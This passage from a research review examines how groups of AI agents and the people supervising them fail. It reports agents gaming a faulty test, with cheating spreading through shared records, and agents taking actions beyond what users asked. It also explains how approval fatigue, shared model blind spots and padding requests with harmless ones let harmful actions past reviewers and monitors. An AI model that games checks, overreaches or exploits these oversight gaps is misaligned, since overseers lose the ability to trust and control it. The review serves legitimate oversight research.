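All of these methods start from a run already known to have failed. Naagarajan and Streif also tested whether software can tell failed runs from successful ones. An AI judge labeled 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence scores ranked them no better than chance. A measure of how far the agent's internal activity departed from that in successful runs did better, scoring a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one 79% of the time. They advise using it only to decide which runs people should review first, because most of its alarms would be false where failures are rare. They tested only agents working alone,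 so their results do not show whether the measure would detect failures that arise from interactions between agents.

### How errors grow under different structures

Kim and colleagues tested single agents and the four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, structure and task set. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Error growth in the logs | Rate of coordination failures |
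|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | none possible |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 12.4% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.8% |

The factor of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the logs, of how much extra work errors caused as they spread. Independent agents could not have got 17 times as many answers wrong, because the single agents already failed 53% of their tasks and no group could fail even twice as often. For whole tasks, Kim and colleagues found that errors grew by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 factor also did not help to predict performance once they had accounted for other features of the groups, such as efficiency. There is stronger evidence that agents whose work nobody checked solved the fewest tasks.

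The hybrid groups had by far the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what. Kim and colleagues blame the complexity of combining a lead agent with direct messages.

The results also depended heavily on the task. Centralized groups solved 63% of a set of financial analysis tasks, compared with 35% for single agents, because different agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. In a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, single agents solved 57% and centralized groups 28%. One of these tasks took a single agent three quick steps. The groups split such tasks between an agent that looked up the recipe, one that checked the inventory and one that did the crafting, and they spent much of their budget on messages.

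*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a calculation to explain why checking should help. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each part has a 5% chance of being wrong, and one wrong part spoils the result. The job then fails with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a lead agent catches three quarters of the errors, the chance that each part stays wrong falls to 1.25%, and the job fails about 12% of the time.

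The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Agents that run on the same model may well misread an instruction in the same way, and a lead agent on that model may accept the misreading as correct. The lead agent would then catch far fewer than three quarters of the errors. This would be a common-cause failure, with the model as the shared component.

Using different models in a group might make the agents' errors less alike. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed groups on web-browsing tasks. Centralized mixed groups scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups using only the stronger model, while decentralized ones scored 2 points higher. But they measured success, so the results do not show whether agents in the mixed groups shared fewer errors.

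### How cheating spreads from agent to agent

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently once it sees what others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one test whose expected answer was wrong, so correct code always failed that test. Vaid instructed agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, its code simply returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

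Vaid ran 17 experiments and preregistered the design and predictions of each. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked, and about 80% of these ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could open a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

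An automatic check assigned the label to any code that passed the visible tests. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence explaining that acceptance worked this way, compared with 4 of 68 that did not read it.

Catching the cheat gave limited protection against copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Vaid suggests that the record may both imply that cheating is allowed and show how to do it. A "rejected" label removes the implied permission, but the agent can still see code that passes the test.

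Warnings worked best when they came early, before a cheat had been labelled "accepted". When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated after seeing an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after seeing one labelled "accepted". A similar note in the shared record made almost no difference.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share of agents cheating after three rounds was 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a cheat does not always spread.

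On the first problem, the cheating spread as a cascade. Testing each agent alone would have given a supervisor little warning. A screen showing the amount of accepted work would have been worse, because in the teams with an automatic check, that number would have risen as the cheating spread.

Restarting the agents may reduce repeat cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had started with an empty record.

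These rates may not carry over to ordinary work, because every task had a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Cheating also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models cheat more may depend on the setting.

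### Measuring the group as a whole

Some failures can't be seen in any single agent's log. Suppose two coding agents each choose at random, at every step, whether to edit file A or file B. If both edit the same file, their changes conflict.

| First agent edits | Second agent edits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | conflict |
| A | B | no conflict |
| B | A | no conflict |
| B | B | conflict |

Half of the first agent's edits to A led to a conflict, and so did half of its edits to B, so its log alone doesn't help predict conflicts. Neither does the second agent's log alone, but the two logs together predict every conflict. Information theorists call this synergy, which is information that several sources carry jointly but not separately. Redundancy is information that each source carries by itself.

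Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 604. If all ten follow the same strategy, their total is always a multiple of ten, so they may alternate forever between guessing 60 each, which is too low, and 61 each, which is too high. To win, some agents must guess differently from others, for instance four guessing 61 and six guessing 60.

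One of Riedl's tests measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtracts how well each agent's guess alone predicts that next error. A positive result means that there is synergy, in that the group's behaviour carries information beyond that of its separate members. The test can miss synergy when redundancy is high, because it subtracts the same information once for every agent that carries it. Riedl also shuffled the data to see what results would arise by chance.

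Across 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, the pooled evidence for synergy was very strong. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, which is no more than chance would produce. The test can therefore help researchers compare designs over hundreds of runs, but a supervisor could not use it to determine whether a particular group is coordinating.

Groups with both synergy and redundancy did better, but neither predicted success by itself. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this to mean that agents need a shared goal as well as complementary roles. It also argues that researchers should run such tests before claiming that a group is more than the sum of its parts.

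### What a supervisor of agents can observe

A robot reports a position and a status, while an agent leaves pages of text, often including its reasons. In Vaid's experiments, agents that copied a cheat often wrote that the record showed it was acceptable. A supervisor who read this would know what had gone wrong, although agents' written reasoning can omit the real cause of their actions. The greater difficulty is the amount of text. Kim and colleagues found that a single agent took about 7 turns per task and a hybrid group took 44, and they estimate that a group of ten agents would need about 157.

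Agents also have no floor plan, and an agent can affect any other that reads its messages or opens its files. The software could still map these contacts from its own records. A supervisor who found one cheat could then look up which agents had opened the record containing it and check those first. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) points out that most methods for diagnosing failures rely on the traces without explicitly using the pattern of who communicates with whom.

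There is also no single number to watch, like a power grid's frequency. The closest candidate in these studies is the share of agents' text that contradicts what other agents have written. Kim and colleagues found a median of 8.1% in failed runs and 2.3% in successful ones. A rising share could warn a supervisor that a group's coordination is failing. But it would not reveal that agents had agreed to cheat, or that they had all made the same mistake because they share a model. Kaminka and Tambe's monitors likewise failed to detect the error when all three helicopters missed the way-point. A person who approves agents' actions one at a time could also miss such cheating or shared mistakes if each action looks reasonable.

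Detecting these failures requires a check that does not depend on the agents' own records. Vaid recommends that a system label code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which the agents cannot see and so cannot write code to fit. Someone has to write those tests correctly, which is much harder for a research report or a business plan than for a program with known correct outputs.

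## Evidence on people overseeing many AI agents

Many companies rely on a person to stop an agent's harmful actions before they happen. The agent works alone until it reaches a step that its software treats as risky, such as running a command or sending a file. It then shows the person a request and continues only if they approve.

An agent's request for approval is a kind of alarm. A software rule triggers it, and most requests need only a click. The main difference is that a floor controller can ignore a deadlock alarm and carry on working, whereas an agent stops until it gets an answer, so the quickest way to end the interruption is to say yes. Alarm fatigue made nurses slower to respond, but people who supervise agents start approving requests without reading them properly, which is called approval fatigue.

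### What people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests from Claude Code, a coding agent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. If 97 in 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer would approve 97 of them, so these rates don't prove that people had stopped reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which may mean that they read plans more closely, but people also reject a plan when they want a different one.

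Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only a small part of the problem.

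The testers had little reason to be careful, since they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. It sells the automatic check it compared with human reviewers.

People change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on another Anthropic study. That share rises to more than 40% by about 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They may be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which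 is closer to how Sheridan described supervisory control. But users who receive no approval requests can object only by interrupting, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users supervise more closely.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examines. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect, which made it impossible to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Reading such a request more carefully would not help, because detection has already failed at the third step, the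 display.

In submissions to the US standards institute in 2026, Perplexity and Anthropic both described approval fatigue as a core weakness. Microsoft argued that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions. Another common proposal is to relax the checks on agents that have proved reliable. But a good record is weaker evidence of reliability for a group of agents than for a single agent, as Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating showed.

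### A model in which more requests can reduce safety

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Software called a guard gives every action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer. Up to a certain number of requests, which Turan calls the reviewer's capacity, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further request lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there:

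chance of catching a dangerous action = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (requests beyond capacity)

Suppose the capacity is 25 requests, an agent takes 100 actions, and the 60th is dangerous. The chances in the second column are invented, and the fourth column follows from the formula.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Chance that the guard sends the dangerous one | Its place among the requests | Chance that the reviewer catches it | Overall chance of stopping it |
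|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 60th | 30% | 30% |
| Half | 95% | 30th | 90% | about 86% |
| A quarter | 70% | 15th | 100% | 70% |

If the guard sends the reviewer too few requests, its own mistakes get through, but too many harmless ones tire the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. The safest setting is therefore somewhere in between. Anyone who wants a harmful action approved could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by surrounding that action with harmless requests.

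Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents. With a capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when the guard sent everything. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting sent 72% and let 22% through, compared with 39%.

The only human data in this calculation are Turan's own labels for how risky each action was. The three "reviewers" whose disagreement Turan measured were an AI model playing different characters. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. About two thirds of the actions were dangerous or needed approval, far more than in ordinary work, so the percentages don't show how many requests a real reviewer should get.

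Anthropic's testers got worse as requests accumulated, which supports the direction of Turan's curve. But their catch rate started at about 17%, whereas Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything. Rest would do very little for a reviewer whose catch rate is that low even when fresh.

Reducing the number of requests may not be enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action let about 40% of the overreaching ones through. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut their requests from 18 to about 11, but they let about 60% of the overreaching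 actions through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then usually said yes when asked. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't contradict Turan's model, but it does show that people can approve too much for reasons other than fatigue.

### Running several agents at once

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Most worked with two to four agents, and three was typical. This is far fewer than the military swarm commander's 100 robots, but the developers had to answer individual agents' questions and judge their work.

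Developers most consistently missed signals that an agent had hit an error or needed clarification, both of which required an immediate response. They often discovered that an agent had been stuck only when they next looked at its window. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the simulated drones' waiting time also came from operators not noticing that a drone needed attention.

To avoid coordination failures, 11 of the 14 developers divided the work so that agents would not work on one another's output. One developer found that when agents' work overlapped, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another. Separating the work reduces the coupling between agents, much as extra spacing does between robots, but it works only for tasks that people can separate.

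Long and colleagues then built a tool that shows which tasks depend on each other, records what each agent has done, and flags agents that need attention. Sixteen developers completed similar short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they finished tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool made it easier to notice a stalled agent, but developers still had to read an agent's work to decide whether it was right.

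Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five. Three agents writing at once would therefore produce text roughly 19 to 26 times faster than their supervisor could read it.

People may still try to check everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 people had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the kinds of answer the system tended to get wrong.

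### Acceptable actions that add up to a failure

Suppose three purchasing agents share a budget of £10,000, and each may spend up to £4,000 on an order. All three check the account at about the same time, see £10,000 available, and request approval for a £4,000 order. Every request is within both the order limit and the budget shown, so the reviewer approves all three, and the company spends £12,000.

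Each agent alone would have stayed within the budget, so this is a coordination failure. A reviewer who reads one request at a time can't detect it, however alert they are, because the missing information is in the other two requests. If the screen also showed the total of approved and pending orders, the problem would be obvious.

A single agent can also cause harm through a series of acceptable steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

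Hossain and colleagues tested four ways to display such requests with 80 volunteers, 20 for each display. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
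| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the relevant steps may have helped further, but the difference from the plain log was small enough to be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

The better displays also took about twice as long to read as the short description. Reviewing 200 requests at 33 seconds each would take nearly two hours. Real reviewers would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, which might make them read less carefully.

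Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which people monitor a system's overall behaviour and change its design. A systemic overseer could notice that the purchasing agents keep overspending and give them a shared record of pending orders. However, systemic overseers often use data covering days or weeks, so they may notice the pattern only after the agents have overspent several budgets.

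### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, arguing that overseeing them for long periods weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents using approvals as a sign of success, a tired reviewer's approvals will reward plans that are easy to skim, which future reviewers may examine even less.

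Their proposed remedies include rotating people between tasks, planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and auditing past decisions. They also recommend that whoever approves an action should not benefit from the approval, but with coding agents, the reviewer is usually the person who wants the work finished.

Mitchell and colleagues base these proposals largely on research in other fields and do not test them on people overseeing agents. Anthropic's experiment used a planted error to measure how alert people were, but did not test whether planting errors regularly makes them more alert. Reviewers might become more careful, or they might learn to recognise only the kinds of error their employer plants.

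Rotation brings in a fresh reviewer, but one who doesn't know what the agent did earlier and would need that history to catch the invoice file. An audit can compare requests that different people approved, so it could find the overspent budget, but only after the company had placed the orders.

### Using an AI model as the first reviewer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways companies can reduce approval requests. A person can approve a whole plan instead of each step, or let the agent act freely inside a closed environment, which is safe only if someone has set it up correctly. Standing permissions also reduce interruptions, but they gradually widen what the agent can do unchecked. An AI monitor can also check actions first. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak argue for this approach in the coding tool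 Cursor because people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests.

In August 2026, Anthropic made its monitor the default for many Claude Code users. The monitor uses the user's messages and the agent's actions to check whether the user authorised each risky action. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders only the actions that the first one flagged.

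In a test on 10,000 real actions, Anthropic found that the two checks together blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the checks would block about 40 harmless actions for every dangerous one they encountered. Sending every blocked action to a person would create another stream of mostly false alarms. Instead, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

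In the experiment with paid testers, the monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. But users often choose which mode to work in, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

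Automated review did less well in Yan's experiment. It let through about 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 40% for people who decided on every action. The tasks may explain the weaker result, since Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, while Yan's agents took everyday actions that the user hadn't requested.

Having a person review the commands that a monitor allows may help less than expected. Anthropic's testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have refused about 16. The testers and the monitor therefore tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those commands appeared harmless.

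The monitor may also share blind spots with the agents it checks, just as a lead agent may share them with other agents built on the same model. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An agent could make the same mistake, even though the monitor never sees the agent's explanations. Anthropic's figures don't show how often the monitor and the agent make the same mistake. Researchers could measure this by testing monitors built on different models against the same set of real mistakes.

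A monitor that only issues warnings still depends on human attention. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 56% of developers accepted malicious code even though a monitor had warned them about it.

Monitoring is also difficult when a lead agent gives another agent a task, because the instruction appears to the second agent's monitor as a request from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the lead agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back. These checks wouldn't catch the overspending by the three purchasing agents, because they share a budget but never hand work to one another.

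Hossain and colleagues' monitor instead tracks which data went into each file, using records that the agent cannot change. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations and, when it could block actions, cut the rate of unsafe outcomes for one agent from 43.3% to 5.0%. A similar monitor could add up the purchasing agents' orders before approving a new one, but someone would first have to specify that the agents share a budget.
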